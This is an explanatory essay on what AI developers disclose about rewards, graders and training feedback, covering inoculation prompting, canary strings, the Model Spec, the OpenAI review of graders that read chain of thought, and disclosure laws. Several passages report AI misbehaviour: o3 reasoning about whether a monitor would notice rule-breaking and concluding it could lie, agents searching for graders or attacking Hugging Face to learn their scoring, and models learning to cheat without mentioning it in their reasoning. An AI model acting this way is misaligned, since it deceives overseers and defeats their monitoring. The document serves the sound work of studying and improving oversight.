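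In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) measured this risk in models trained on reckless advice under an instruction that asked for it. When someone typed the instruction into the trained models, between 12% and 32% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned in the comparisons that could show an effect. Keeping the wording secret wouldn't help much, because a translation could also work. Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with an invented token, which they deleted from the finished model so that no user could type it. In one test this lowered the rate from 32% to 0.1%. They could publish the whole method safely for most purposes, but an attacker with a copy of the model's weights could still recover much of the behaviour in one of three models and some of it in another. The token also failed against flattery and harassment.

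Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has already used the simpler form, inoculation prompting, in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Whether a secret rule disciplines a model

Telling a model nothing about its scorer does not remove its motive to look for it or stop it from looking. OpenAI examined part of o3's reinforcement learning and found that the model reasoned increasingly about how it might be scored or watched, though nobody had trained it to. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which it recognised that it was taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also searched its working files for a grader more often. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), as summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, found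 that the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation was scored.

Random scoring weights have an advantage as a defence against gaming because nobody can discover them in advance. They lead a worker who dislikes risk to balance effort across tasks, but the following argument, which is an inference from how training works and not an experimental result, suggests that they wouldn't do the same for a model.

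Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns the highest average reward. In the earlier example of a worker dividing ten hours between code and documentation, every split earned 5 on average, and he chose an even split only because he disliked risk. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't penalize risk, so random scoring weights would not push a model towards or away from balance.

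The result is worse if the developer chooses the weights once and hides them. Suppose the hidden weights favour code, so that answers that are all code always score 8 and answers that are all documentation score 2. The model will soon drift towards code without ever seeing the formula, because each score reveals a little of it.

Unlike the employer, the developer can build a dislike of risk into the reward. If it sets the reward to the square root of each score after the toss, an even split earns more on average than a lopsided one, so training favours balance. But the developer, like the employer, could get the same result without a coin or secrecy by basing the reward on the lower of the two totals.

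Surprise checks are different because they can lower the average reward for cheating. Suppose cheating gains a model 1 point per answer and the developer inspects a random 5% of answers. A 10-point penalty lowers a cheating model's score by only 0.5 points per answer on average, so the model still gains by cheating. A 30-point penalty lowers it by 1.5 points, which is more than cheating gains. The developer could announce the inspection rate and the penalty, provided the model can't tell which answers will be inspected. If it can, it will learn to behave well only on those.

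The argument covers what training rewards, but a capable model may also reason about the risk of being caught. In one OpenAI transcript, o3 considered breaking a rule against using code, decided a monitor might notice, and thought it had better comply. In another, it inferred that nobody could check its answers and that it could therefore lie. Uncertainty about oversight may restrain such a model, but only while it believes someone could be watching.

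### Keeping disclosures out of training

Developers who want to publish details about scoring without training their next models on them need a way to recognise those details later. The usual tool is a marker string, or canary string, which is a long, unique sequence of characters that an author puts in a document so that developers can filter the document out of their training data. *Reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a collection of language tests from 2022 whose creators wanted models to work out the answers rather than memorise them.

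A marker is only a request not to train on a test, and *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that it does nothing to stop a developer who wants to. *Excess Separability* (2026) also reports that markers aren't widely used, and that four well-known tests (ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU) have none.

The marker is also lost when people describe a document in their own words. After OpenAI's instructions to its raters leaked, several news sites repeated the details. A marker in the original would have helped a developer exclude that document, but not the coverage. Filters that look for copied text have a similar weakness. Before generating new training questions, *Legal-R1* (2026) removes source documents that share a run of 20 words or word-parts with a test, because a paraphrase made from a contaminated source is difficult to detect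 afterwards. Such a filter is much less suited to explanations of a reward rule than to exam questions, because exam questions have a fixed wording and a rule can be explained in many ways.

Authors can instead encrypt a file and publish the key, a method *BetterBench* (2024) accepts for test data. This stops automatic collection but lets any person read the file. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some collection systems undo it. Encryption could work for a table of preference data, but it would be a poor way to publish an explanation for ordinary users.

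Markers can also help detect a leak. *AgentFairBench* (2026) attaches one to every question in its private test set, so a model that reproduces the marker may have trained on those questions. But the same marker appears in the project's public files, so the model could have got it from there instead. A separate marker for the private questions would be more informative.

Without a marker, it is hard to tell whether a model has trained on a particular document. *Excess Separability* cites a detector that examined a model's internal activity and scored 54.0 and 51.9 at the two lowest levels of repetition, where guessing would score 50. A developer that forgot to filter a disclosure out of its training data might therefore never find out that its model had trained on it.

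Delaying publication protects a reward rule only if the developer has stopped using it by the time it publishes, because models trained later can learn from what was published. Community Notes withholds its ratings for 48 hours, which helps against attempts to influence a new note but doesn't keep the ratings from a model trained a year later. Outsiders also lose the chance to object while the rule is in use. Under a six-month delay, OpenAI would have disclosed the thumbs-up reward behind ChatGPT's flattery long after withdrawing the update.

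Private test sets are not published, but someone still has to show the questions to the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep the questions, as Arena's contestants do. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the questions.

As a compromise, *Excess Separability* recommends that test creators keep a random share of the questions private and publish the rest. Suppose each part has 500 questions, and a model answers 85% of the public ones correctly but only 70% of the private ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points, so the model has probably seen the public questions. Test creators have to plan for this split at the start, because writing a matching set afterwards is expensive.

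The comparison reveals memorised answers, but it can miss a flaw in the scoring. If the grader gives extra credit for long answers, a model that has learned to pad its answers will score equally well on both halves.

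## What companies publish about training and reward

OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their feedback processes private, but each publishes a long statement of how it wants its models to behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Both have also disclosed some facts about training, including a mistake that no outsider could have found. Readers couldn't use any of this to work out how much reward a given answer earns, but they can use it to check other things.

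### Statements of intended behaviour

OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. In August 2026, for instance, it clarified how its models should handle false premises and removed outdated guidance for older models. Anthropic released its current constitution in January 2026. Both companies use the CC0 licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text without permission, so a rival could train its own model on it.

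OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains and tests its models against the Spec but leaves out details such as "the exact training recipe", because those may change even if the intended behaviour stays the same.

Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for its model, Claude, and discloses more about how it uses the document in training. Claude uses the text to produce training material, including sample conversations, answers that fit the stated values, and rankings of possible answers. Each ranking records a preference, as a human rater's click does, but a model makes the choice, guided by a public document. Readers therefore know one of the standards behind Claude's training, but not how much these rankings count relative to other sources of reward, or what happens when the text could support either answer.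 Anthropic described an earlier version of this approach in 2023, in which a model was trained to criticise and revise its own answers according to a set of principles.

Both companies hope that publication will help people tell faults from behavior the developer intended. In one Model Spec example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. A good answer mentions the heavy regulation and then supplies the plan, while one that opens with ethical questions breaks the rules. A user who gets a lecture can point to this passage as evidence that OpenAI didn't intend it.

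OpenAI's Model Spec is a less certain guide to recent changes, because OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. When a model departs from the Spec, its training may not reflect the current text yet, or the model may have learned the wrong behaviour by accident. A reader who notices the departure usually can't tell which of these caused it.

In a section of the Model Spec on reward, OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Nobody can check this by reading ChatGPT's answers, since an answer that keeps someone on the site may also be useful to them. A proper check would require a list of the reward signals and their weights, which OpenAI has not published.

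### Testing models against the Model Spec

OpenAI measures how well its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a public test of 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. In one conversation, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the model should write just one even though the user asks for three.

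GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, reads the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what counts as compliance, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It scores each answer five times, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Chance could easily explain the gap between the last two.

The highest-scoring model also graded the test, so it may have marked its own misreadings of the Spec as correct. Guo and Wolfe reduced this risk by checking the grading notes against sample answers that people had labelled. The test also has fewer than three conversations for each point it covers and doesn't weight them by importance. A model could regularly break one serious rule and still score well, which is why OpenAI uses more detailed tests for particular dangers.

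### Whether the texts help manipulators

Someone who wants forbidden help could search these documents for a way around the rules, but they would find little of use on the most dangerous subjects. The Model Spec includes some rules that no user or developer can override, so a person who wants to make a bomb would learn only that no instruction should get the model to help.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* makes the related argument that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate into behaving badly. But Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgment, which depends on context, and users can lie about context. The published text might show them which kinds of lies are likely to work. They could learn much the same by trying several on the chatbot, so publication probably saves them little effort.

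A direct test would give the document to one group of attackers but not another, then compare their success rates. Guo and Wolfe's results can't settle the question because their conversations simulate ordinary users, not people trying to trick the model.

### Graders that read a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat. It is a reliable record of the model's reasoning only if training has not rewarded the model for making it look good.

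Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 coding tasks and mentions the cheating in its reasoning on 80 of them. A grader that reads the reasoning gives those 80 attempts a lower reward. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it. On a hard task, cheating without mentioning it earns more reward because the cheating still passes the tests. If the model then cheats on 60 tasks and mentions it on 6, a developer who counts the mentions will think that cheating has fallen by more than 90%, when it has fallen by 40%.

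An outsider who reads the finished model's reasoning would find six admissions of cheating in 1,000 tasks, the same number as in a model that cheated six times and admitted it every time. Only the developer's records show what the graders read during training.

OpenAI has admitted that graders read the models' reasoning during part of the reinforcement learning for some recent models. It discovered this by building a tool to detect the problem and running it on past training. It then showed a draft of its account to Redwood Research, an outside group of AI safety researchers, which responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

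According to the review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Anthropic had made the same mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The percentages may not be comparable, since Redwood Research could not tell whether OpenAI's figure covered all of the reinforcement learning or only part of it.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage. It found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores. A separate measure of how well the reasoning can be monitored stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. When OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, this measure was unaffected, but OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

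Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. It still worried about rare statements. If the model mentioned wanting power in one of every 1,000 attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader penalized only those attempts, the penalty would apply to 0.1% of 1.5% of attempts, or 15 in every million. (The review gives 150, apparently a multiplication error.) The model could learn to leave out such statements while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would necessarily detect the change.

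The comparison of scores was too coarse to detect a small effect. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree about 3% of the time even if neither had seen the reasoning, so Redwood Research could not rule out that seeing it had changed 1% of the affected grader's scores. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, up to 1.5 billion of them could have come from attempts with altered scores. That might still be more reinforcement learning than was used in almost any study of how quickly this kind of damage occurs.

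OpenAI had also run experiments in which different amounts of such training did not change various properties of a model's reasoning. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood Research found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but thought that rare statements about a model's goals might respond differently. It put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at roughly 3%.

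The review is an example of experts checking a disclosure, which the experiments on trust did not test. The first draft left out crucial information, so Redwood Research struggled to evaluate it, and OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. The reviewer still found the final version reasonable only for readers who gave OpenAI some benefit of the doubt, and "absolutely not convincing" for anyone who assumed that the company had selected its evidence to reassure them. Redwood Research has some reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it would like to do more of these reviews, but it made this criticism anyway.

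The disclosure was of almost no use to manipulators, because knowing that one grader read the reasoning in 1.5% of attempts doesn't help anyone fake a rating or get around a refusal. A later model trained on the disclosure might learn that graders sometimes read its reasoning, so developers have a reason to filter the disclosure out of their training data.

Even a promise that graders never see a model's reasoning would not guarantee that the reasoning is faithful. Redwood Research points out that rewards for final answers can also change how a model reasons. Developers also sometimes train new models on the output of older ones, and a new model may inherit habits that an older one learned by mistake. The reviewer thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning.

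OpenAI has since added results from its monitoring tests to the system cards of several existing models, including o3 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. (A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model.) OpenAI also released code and data so that other developers can report comparable results, though some of the tests rely on private data. These tests could reveal a general decline, but they would probably not show if a model stopped making a statement that it used to make once in 1,000 attempts.

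### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Most facts about feedback are still private. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) tries to measure how many by scoring 13 AI developers on 100 indicators, with one point for each fact a company discloses clearly enough. Seven companies prepared their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public material, using an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

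The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in any year, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights but still scored only 32 and 26. As Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) explains, the score measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is.

Companies changed less than the drop in the average score since 2024 suggests. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added new ones. They also scored four companies for the first time. All four received low scores, and without them the average would be about 50.

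Companies' declining cooperation is a better sign of growing secrecy. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to prepare a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral both prepared one in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies can use these reports to disclose things they have not published elsewhere, so the lack of a report may partly explain why Mistral's score fell by 37 points.

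The researchers also have ties to the industry. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Klyman took a job at Google, one of the companies they scored, but only after the scores were final.

Several indicators concern feedback and the people who supply it. The Index gives invented answers to show companies what would earn each point.

| What the Index asks | An answer that would earn the point |
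|---|---|
| Which of the company's products supply most of the user data for training? | Only our chatbot and our social media platform |
| Who supplies most of the new data made by people? | Our own team and one named outside firm |
| What instructions do those people receive? | The instructions for each supplier |
| How does the company treat data workers? | Their pay, the main countries they work in, and their protections |
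| What is the AI-generated data for? | One model writes training examples, and another writes answers for people to compare |

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3, gives OpenAI no points for any of these. On the first 29 indicators, which concern data and computing, it scored one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. OpenAI disclosed that it trained o3 partly on information from users, human trainers and researchers, but the assessors found its account of how it acquired data too unclear.

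The Index is itself a published scoring rule, so companies could game it. Every indicator is worth one point, so a company gains as much by reporting how much clean water it used in training as by publishing its instructions to raters. It can even earn the point on data workers by admitting that it doesn't know how its suppliers treat them. A company that wanted to raise its score easily would start with the facts least likely to embarrass it. This kind of gaming does little harm, because the public still learns something true.

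The data indicators cover where feedback comes from and what instructions people receive, but not how much each source counts toward the reward. A company could truthfully report that it trains on users' votes, and get full marks, without revealing whether those votes make up 10% or 40% of the reward. In the earlier example of the weak business plan, that difference determined whether the model learned to give frank feedback or to flatter the user.

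### Reasons for keeping the rest private

Developers rarely publish their raters' instructions, reward models or the weights they give to different rewards, and they disclose little about how they use votes. Common reasons for secrecy are gaming, competition, legal exposure and safety. Each is a much stronger reason to withhold some of this information than the rest.

The risk of gaming is a much better reason to withhold a reward model than to withhold instructions that thousands of contractors have already read. For the weights given to each signal in the reward, the strength of that reason falls in between. The exact weight of votes would help someone planning to fake them, but a statement that votes make up less than a tenth of the reward would help critics more than attackers.

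Competition explains why OpenAI's account of the grading mistake left out the total amount of reinforcement learning. Redwood Research said this figure was commercially sensitive, but also considered it the most important fact missing from the account. A reward model is commercially valuable too, because building one takes a great deal of paid work that a rival with a copy could skip. Competition is a much weaker reason to withhold a plain list of the signals a company uses, because a rival could guess most of it.

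Developers can sometimes give reviewers much of what they need while keeping a commercial secret. Redwood Research suggested that OpenAI publish the average difference between rewards from graders with access to the model's reasoning and rewards from graders without it, divided by the typical spread of rewards. For example, a difference of 0.02 points and a typical spread of 2 points would give 1%. This ratio would show how strongly the reasoning affected reward without revealing the size of the training run. Reviewers would still need the size to judge the total effect, but OpenAI could give it to an auditor in confidence.

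Companies may disclose so little about copyright and licences because listing the works they copied could expose them to lawsuits. Stanford CRFM has found them secretive in this area in all three editions. Contracts can also prevent disclosure, so Stanford CRFM gives a company the point on payments for licensed data if it discloses such a restriction. Neither reason applies to most of what a company tells its own raters, such as whether to prefer short answers.

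Safety is a good reason to hide the details of filters that catch dangerous requests, but not to hide whether graders read a model's reasoning. Safety reviewers need to know that before they rely on the reasoning as evidence.

OpenAI says it leaves its training methods out of the Model Spec because they may change. That reason makes sense for a statement of intended behaviour, but OpenAI could describe the methods in a separate document and update it whenever they changed.

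## Proposals and laws on who should be told what

When OpenAI added users' votes to ChatGPT's reward in April 2025, it didn't mention the change in its release note. Researchers had already designed a document that would give such a change its own dated entry. Others have listed what developers should disclose about human feedback, and some have worked out how to test a company's claim that disclosure would help people game its system. Lawmakers have so far focused on training data and safety plans, and have required little disclosure about rewards.

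### A running record of the reward

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a six-part template for recording what an automated system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, and how it changes after release.

| Part | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, the dates during which this reward applies, and whom to contact |
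| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures the developer watches and why it left them out, and known cases of reward hacking |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, who else has an interest in it, whether it explains its decisions, and how people can contest them |
| Implementation | How the developer built the reward and scaled its terms, how it collects, filters and reweights data, how often it retrains, and which technical choices matter most |
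| Evaluation | Tests before release, how far their results apply to real users, any surprises since, and the standards the system must meet |
| System maintenance | When the developer will revise the report, what would force an earlier revision, and a log of changes and the reasons for them |

The log is the main difference from a model card, the short document developers often publish with a model. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of model cards would not explain why designers chose an objective or what evidence would make them reconsider it. They want the developer to set a timetable for revisions and name events that would bring one forward, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold or a group exercising its right to demand an audit.

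For the April 2025 update, OpenAI would have had to list users' votes as part of the reward, explain how it had scaled them, and list them again among the measures it used to judge the update. A reader who compared the two entries could have seen that OpenAI judged the update partly by the same kind of feedback it had used as a reward. The report would still have contained no test result for sycophancy.

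Gilbert and colleagues wrote a sample report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with its users' feedback. Meta had already shared the underlying language model and its model cards with researchers. Their report added questions about how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead it to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto the chatbot's operation.

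The template works only if the developer answers candidly, and it doesn't separate sensitive entries, such as how a company filters votes, from the rest. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a companion paper on policy, lists trade regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission as one audience, and expresses the hope that the reports will eventually support a certification procedure. Under such a procedure, a company could show the sensitive entries only to the regulator.

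### What to ask about human feedback

Casper and colleagues drew up a list specifically for RLHF, with the risk that each item could expose.

| What to disclose | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The first stage of training and its data | Biases the model had before any feedback |
| How the company selected and trained its raters | Malicious, unrepresentative or unqualified raters |
| How it chose the examples they rated | Unrepresentative examples, or too few designed to provoke bad answers |
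| The type of feedback, such as comparisons or scores | Feedback that is too scarce or too simple |
| Quality checks and how consistent raters are | Weak quality control |
| The formula for fitting the reward model, and how it treats disagreement | A mistaken model of what raters want |
| Tests of the reward model, including attempts to fool it | Rewards for the wrong behaviour |
| Tests of the finished model, including for dangerous abilities such as deception | Harmful behaviour that training missed or caused |
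| Audits, expected failures, and plans to detect and correct them | Risks the company knows about and how ready it is for them |

They want companies to disclose these details to the public, to auditors or to both, at least for high-stakes uses, but they don't specify who should get each item. Their main worry about publication is that details of how to build a capable model might help people misuse AI, not that people would game the feedback. They argue that descriptions of safety measures rarely carry that risk, and that a company can show auditors the ones that do.

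The list has no entry for how multiple rewards are weighted against each other, probably because RLHF in 2023 usually used a single reward model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also lacks one, but the Reward Reports template covers these weights in its entry on how the developer scaled the reward terms.

Lambert and colleagues put their proposals as questions, several of which a developer could answer only by running experiments:

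- How much of a reward model's taste comes from the language model it started as, and how much from the raters?
- Do paid raters follow their instructions or their own values, and does repetitive work change their preferences?
- How many people does it take to represent a population?
- Should a comparison of answers about healthcare count for the same as one about food?
- Does the reward keep rising during training after the reward model's accuracy has peaked?
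- Did the finished model change in the ways the written instructions intended?

They also want better tests of reward models. Developers usually hold back some of the raters' choices and check how often the reward model agrees with them, but this can't reveal a flaw shared by all the choices. Another test is to reword an answer without changing its meaning and see whether the score changes. Suppose a reward model scores the cautious answer about tomato leaves 1.8 and a reworded version 0.4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it predicts that raters would prefer the original 80% of the time, although both versions give the same advice. Developers could also compare the scores of harmful and neutral texts, and search for odd strings of words that score unexpectedly well.

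Outsiders can do this kind of testing on a finished chatbot even if its developer has published nothing about it. Lambert and colleagues point out that outsiders can't test a private reward model this way, although the developer may use the same one to train its next chatbot. This is a good reason to give outsiders access to reward models, but anyone who has a list of strings that score too highly can use it for gaming until the developer fixes the problem. The developer could publish how many such strings it found and give the strings themselves to an auditor.

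### Testing the claim that disclosure invites gaming

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, explain why regulators and courts should check a company's warnings about gaming before accepting them. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent acts on behalf of a principal but has its own interests, and the principal can't easily see what it does. Here the principal is the public, and the agent is the organisation that designs or uses an algorithm. The organisation may spend too little on accuracy, or correct only the mistakes that people will blame on it, and secrecy lets it hide both. New York City, for instance, cites gaming and trade secrets as reasons for not explaining its school admissions lottery to parents.

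According to Cofone and Strandburg, a disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold:

1. The measure is a loose enough substitute for what the decision maker really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost to them.
4. The change improves their score without making them more deserving.

Only the company can choose its goals, training data and type of model, so disclosing those choices doesn't meet the second condition. The length and wording of a chatbot's answers often meet all four conditions, because a developer can easily change them through training.

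An outsider needs to know how often the measure is wrong to judge whether it is loose. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore start with an error profile, which shows how often a system grants undeserved benefits, how often it denies deserved ones, and how both rates differ between groups. They would also require figures on how decisions turn out for each group. An average can hide large differences between groups. A system could be 97% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for another but still be 90% accurate overall, if the second group made up about 22% of the people it judged.

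They argue that publishing these figures raises no legitimate concern about gaming or trade secrets, and that the law should therefore require it whenever the decisions matter to society. The pattern of errors then determines how seriously to take a warning about gaming.

| Pattern of errors | What it suggests about gaming | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors in any group | Gaming is probably difficult | Explain any unusual weakness that would make it easy |
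| Many errors of both kinds | Someone who gets round the rule may be correcting a mistake | Disclose extensively |
| A moderate number, evenly spread | Gaming may be a real problem | Show why it is more likely than people correcting mistakes |
| A moderate number, lopsided or unequal between groups | The design may be careless or self-serving | Justify the pattern, or disclose more |

The organisation's record can also undermine its argument. If it already gives many people benefits they don't deserve, it can't have tried very hard to prevent the errors that gaming would add. Cofone and Strandburg treat that inconsistency as a warning sign, not as proof of bad faith.

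Their presumption that an accurate measure is hard to game is less reliable for AI. Suppose an automated grader passes only 2% of wrong answers. A developer with its own copy of the grader could test 100 wrong drafts and have an 87% chance of finding at least one that passes, if the drafts' results are independent. A reward process's error rate on ordinary answers should therefore be reported with its error rate on answers designed to fool it.

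### One reward process, item by item

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to help with homework. Half of the reward comes from an automated grader that marks factual answers right or wrong. Another 40% comes from a reward model trained on teachers' comparisons of essays and explanations, and the last 10% comes from students' thumbs-up votes. The company also uses the grader and the reward model to rank other companies' chatbots on a public leaderboard, so those companies have a reason to game both.

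Teachers check the grader on 500 correct and 500 wrong answers in each of two languages.

| Language | Wrong answers the grader passed | Correct answers it failed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40 (8%) | 45 (9%) |
| Spanish | 150 (30%) | 50 (10%) |

The error rate is 8.5% in English and 20% in Spanish. If 90% of students use English, the overall rate is just under 10%, so publishing only that figure would hide the problem. Under what Cofone and Strandburg call phased disclosure, the company publishes both rates and has to explain the Spanish one. If it can't, it must disclose more, such as how it tested the grader in Spanish. If that doesn't settle the matter, an auditor examines the grader itself. Cofone and Strandburg don't think critics should always have to prove a problem first, and would often prefer to start by requiring companies to disclose a set of facts that nobody can game.

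The table applies their approach to the rest of the process.

| Item | Audience | Timing | Risk of gaming | Value for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and list of reward signals | Public | At release | Very low | Shows whether popularity earns reward |
| Weight of each signal | Public in ranges, auditor exactly | At release and after each change | Low for ranges, moderate for exact figures | Shows whether votes could outweigh accuracy |
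| Error rates by language | Public | At release, then quarterly | Low | Reveals neglected groups of students |
| Error rates by length and style of answer | Auditor first, then public | Public after repair | High before repair | Shows which features earn too much |
| Teachers' instructions, numbers and qualifications | Public | When rating starts | Low | Shows whose judgment the model learns and what they look for |
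| Teachers' comparisons, without personal details | Vetted researchers | After the company replaces the reward model fitted to them | Moderate | Lets others study bias and disagreement |
| Reward model | Auditor | Before release | High | Allows direct tests |
| Hidden checks and vote filters | Auditor | While in use | Very high | Shows whether they catch false feedback |
| Log of changes | Public | On the day of each change | Very low | Links a change in behaviour to a possible cause |

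Error rates appear twice because Cofone and Strandburg's assurance about gaming doesn't cover every way of dividing them. They have in mind groups of people, who usually can't change group to get a better decision, whereas a developer can easily change the length of its chatbot's answers. If the company announced that its grader passed 40% of wrong answers over 500 words but only 5% of shorter ones, rivals would have a reason to pad their chatbots' answers. The auditor needs those figures immediately, and the public can have them once the company has fixed the grader.

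The company could still publish test results for its checks and filters. If an auditor plants 1,000 false votes and the filter catches 900, the company can report that it catches about 90% of that kind of vote without telling attackers anything about how to avoid it.

### Captured auditors, leaks and missing error rates

Many of the proposals in the table depend on an auditor, who may go easy on a company to keep its contract. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that every intermediary creates a new principal-agent problem, because the public must trust the intermediary too. They regard public disclosure as the gold standard and suggest other audiences mainly for details that people could misuse or that need expert interpretation. They recommend paying attention to who funds auditors, and using expert government agencies mainly to oversee private firms. Companies can capture agencies too, which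 is one reason many people oppose a dedicated regulator for algorithms. Unions or public interest groups could also receive information, perhaps with a legal duty of loyalty to the people they represent.

An auditor of the homework chatbot would also need to understand teaching and machine learning. Few people are expert in both, so a company might mislead a capable auditor about the field they know less well. Auditors can make it easier for others to notice this by publishing their reasoning, as Redwood Research did when it reviewed OpenAI's mistake with graders that read models' reasoning.

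Sharing information with more people makes capture less likely but leaks more likely. If each of 20 research groups has an independent 2% chance of leaking the teachers' comparisons in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%. Confidentiality agreements let a company sue after a leak, but they can't make the data secret again. Cofone and Strandburg also discuss "walled gardens", in which approved researchers can run only certain kinds of test. The company could keep the reward model on its own computers and let the researchers submit answers to it. It would need to limit the number of requests, because someone who can score enough answers can train a fairly good imitation of the model.

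Error rates are hardest to produce for open-ended answers. Cofone and Strandburg developed their test mainly for systems that answer yes or no. The homework grader is one, but the reward model that scores essays is not, since teachers may reasonably disagree about which essay is better. For systems like the reward model, Cofone and Strandburg suggest substitutes, such as measuring whether the system leans in a particular direction or whether an audit finds that it does worse for some groups.

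When nobody knows the right decisions, people would compare outcomes between groups instead. That works for loans, because anyone can compare approval rates, but it works badly for reward models, whose scores are comparable only between answers to the same question. If Spanish essays scored 1 on average and English ones 2, this wouldn't show that the reward model undervalued Spanish.

A better test would use pairs of answers. Suppose five teachers judge 1,000 pairs in one language and all agree on which answer is better in 600 of them. If the reward model scores the other answer higher in 60 of those, its error rate on clear cases is 10%. No error rate can be calculated for the 400 pairs on which the teachers disagreed, but the company can report how they split and which answer the reward model scored higher. It can then repeat the test in the other language. The auditor should choose the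 pairs, because a company could make its reward model look accurate by choosing easy ones.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that a decision maker who relies on an algorithm for important decisions without estimating how often it is wrong has failed a minimum standard, and that policymakers might ban the algorithm until someone supplies the error rates. This is reasonable for a lender or the homework grader, but it would be harsh for the essay scorer, whose owner might have tested it carefully and found that half the cases had no right answer.

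### California's law on training data

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a summary of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover. They include who owns or supplied the datasets, roughly how large they are, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work, when the developer collected them, and whether it used synthetic data.

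Developers train on votes and comparisons, so a summary should probably cover them. The homework company might have to disclose that it has such data, that some of it is personal, and that it is still collecting more. But none of the twelve topics covers raters' instructions, how a company combines judgments, or the weight of each reward. The closest topic is how the data serves the system's purpose, and the company could probably address it by writing that votes help make answers more useful.

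The law took effect in January 2026. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that the law doesn't require developers to publish model weights, system architecture or the full contents of their datasets. It exempts some systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence. It has no enforcement provision, so enforcement depends on California's attorney general choosing to act under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

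xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to grant a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement while the case continued. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract", because the company had not shown how its own datasets differed from its competitors'. Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty.

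The ruling resembles Cofone and Strandburg's approach, since a general appeal to secrecy wasn't enough. But xAI would have had to make a specific case anyway, because a company seeking a preliminary injunction has to show it is likely to win. The judge didn't rule that the law was constitutional, and xAI may still produce better evidence.

xAI also argued that forced publication of trade secrets takes its property without compensation. Cofone and Strandburg point out that disclosure under a government mandate isn't misappropriation, so it can't violate trade secret law. That doesn't answer a claim under the Constitution, however. Mondaq considers this claim worth watching, partly because the law covers systems that developers released before the state enacted it.

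xAI argued on free speech grounds that California was indirectly trying to influence its models' opinions by targeting their data. Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support this. He thought the law probably compelled only commercial speech, because it gives people information they need to choose between AI models. A law on rewards might face a stronger version of xAI's objection, since a developer can tell raters directly in its instructions which opinions or tone it wants.

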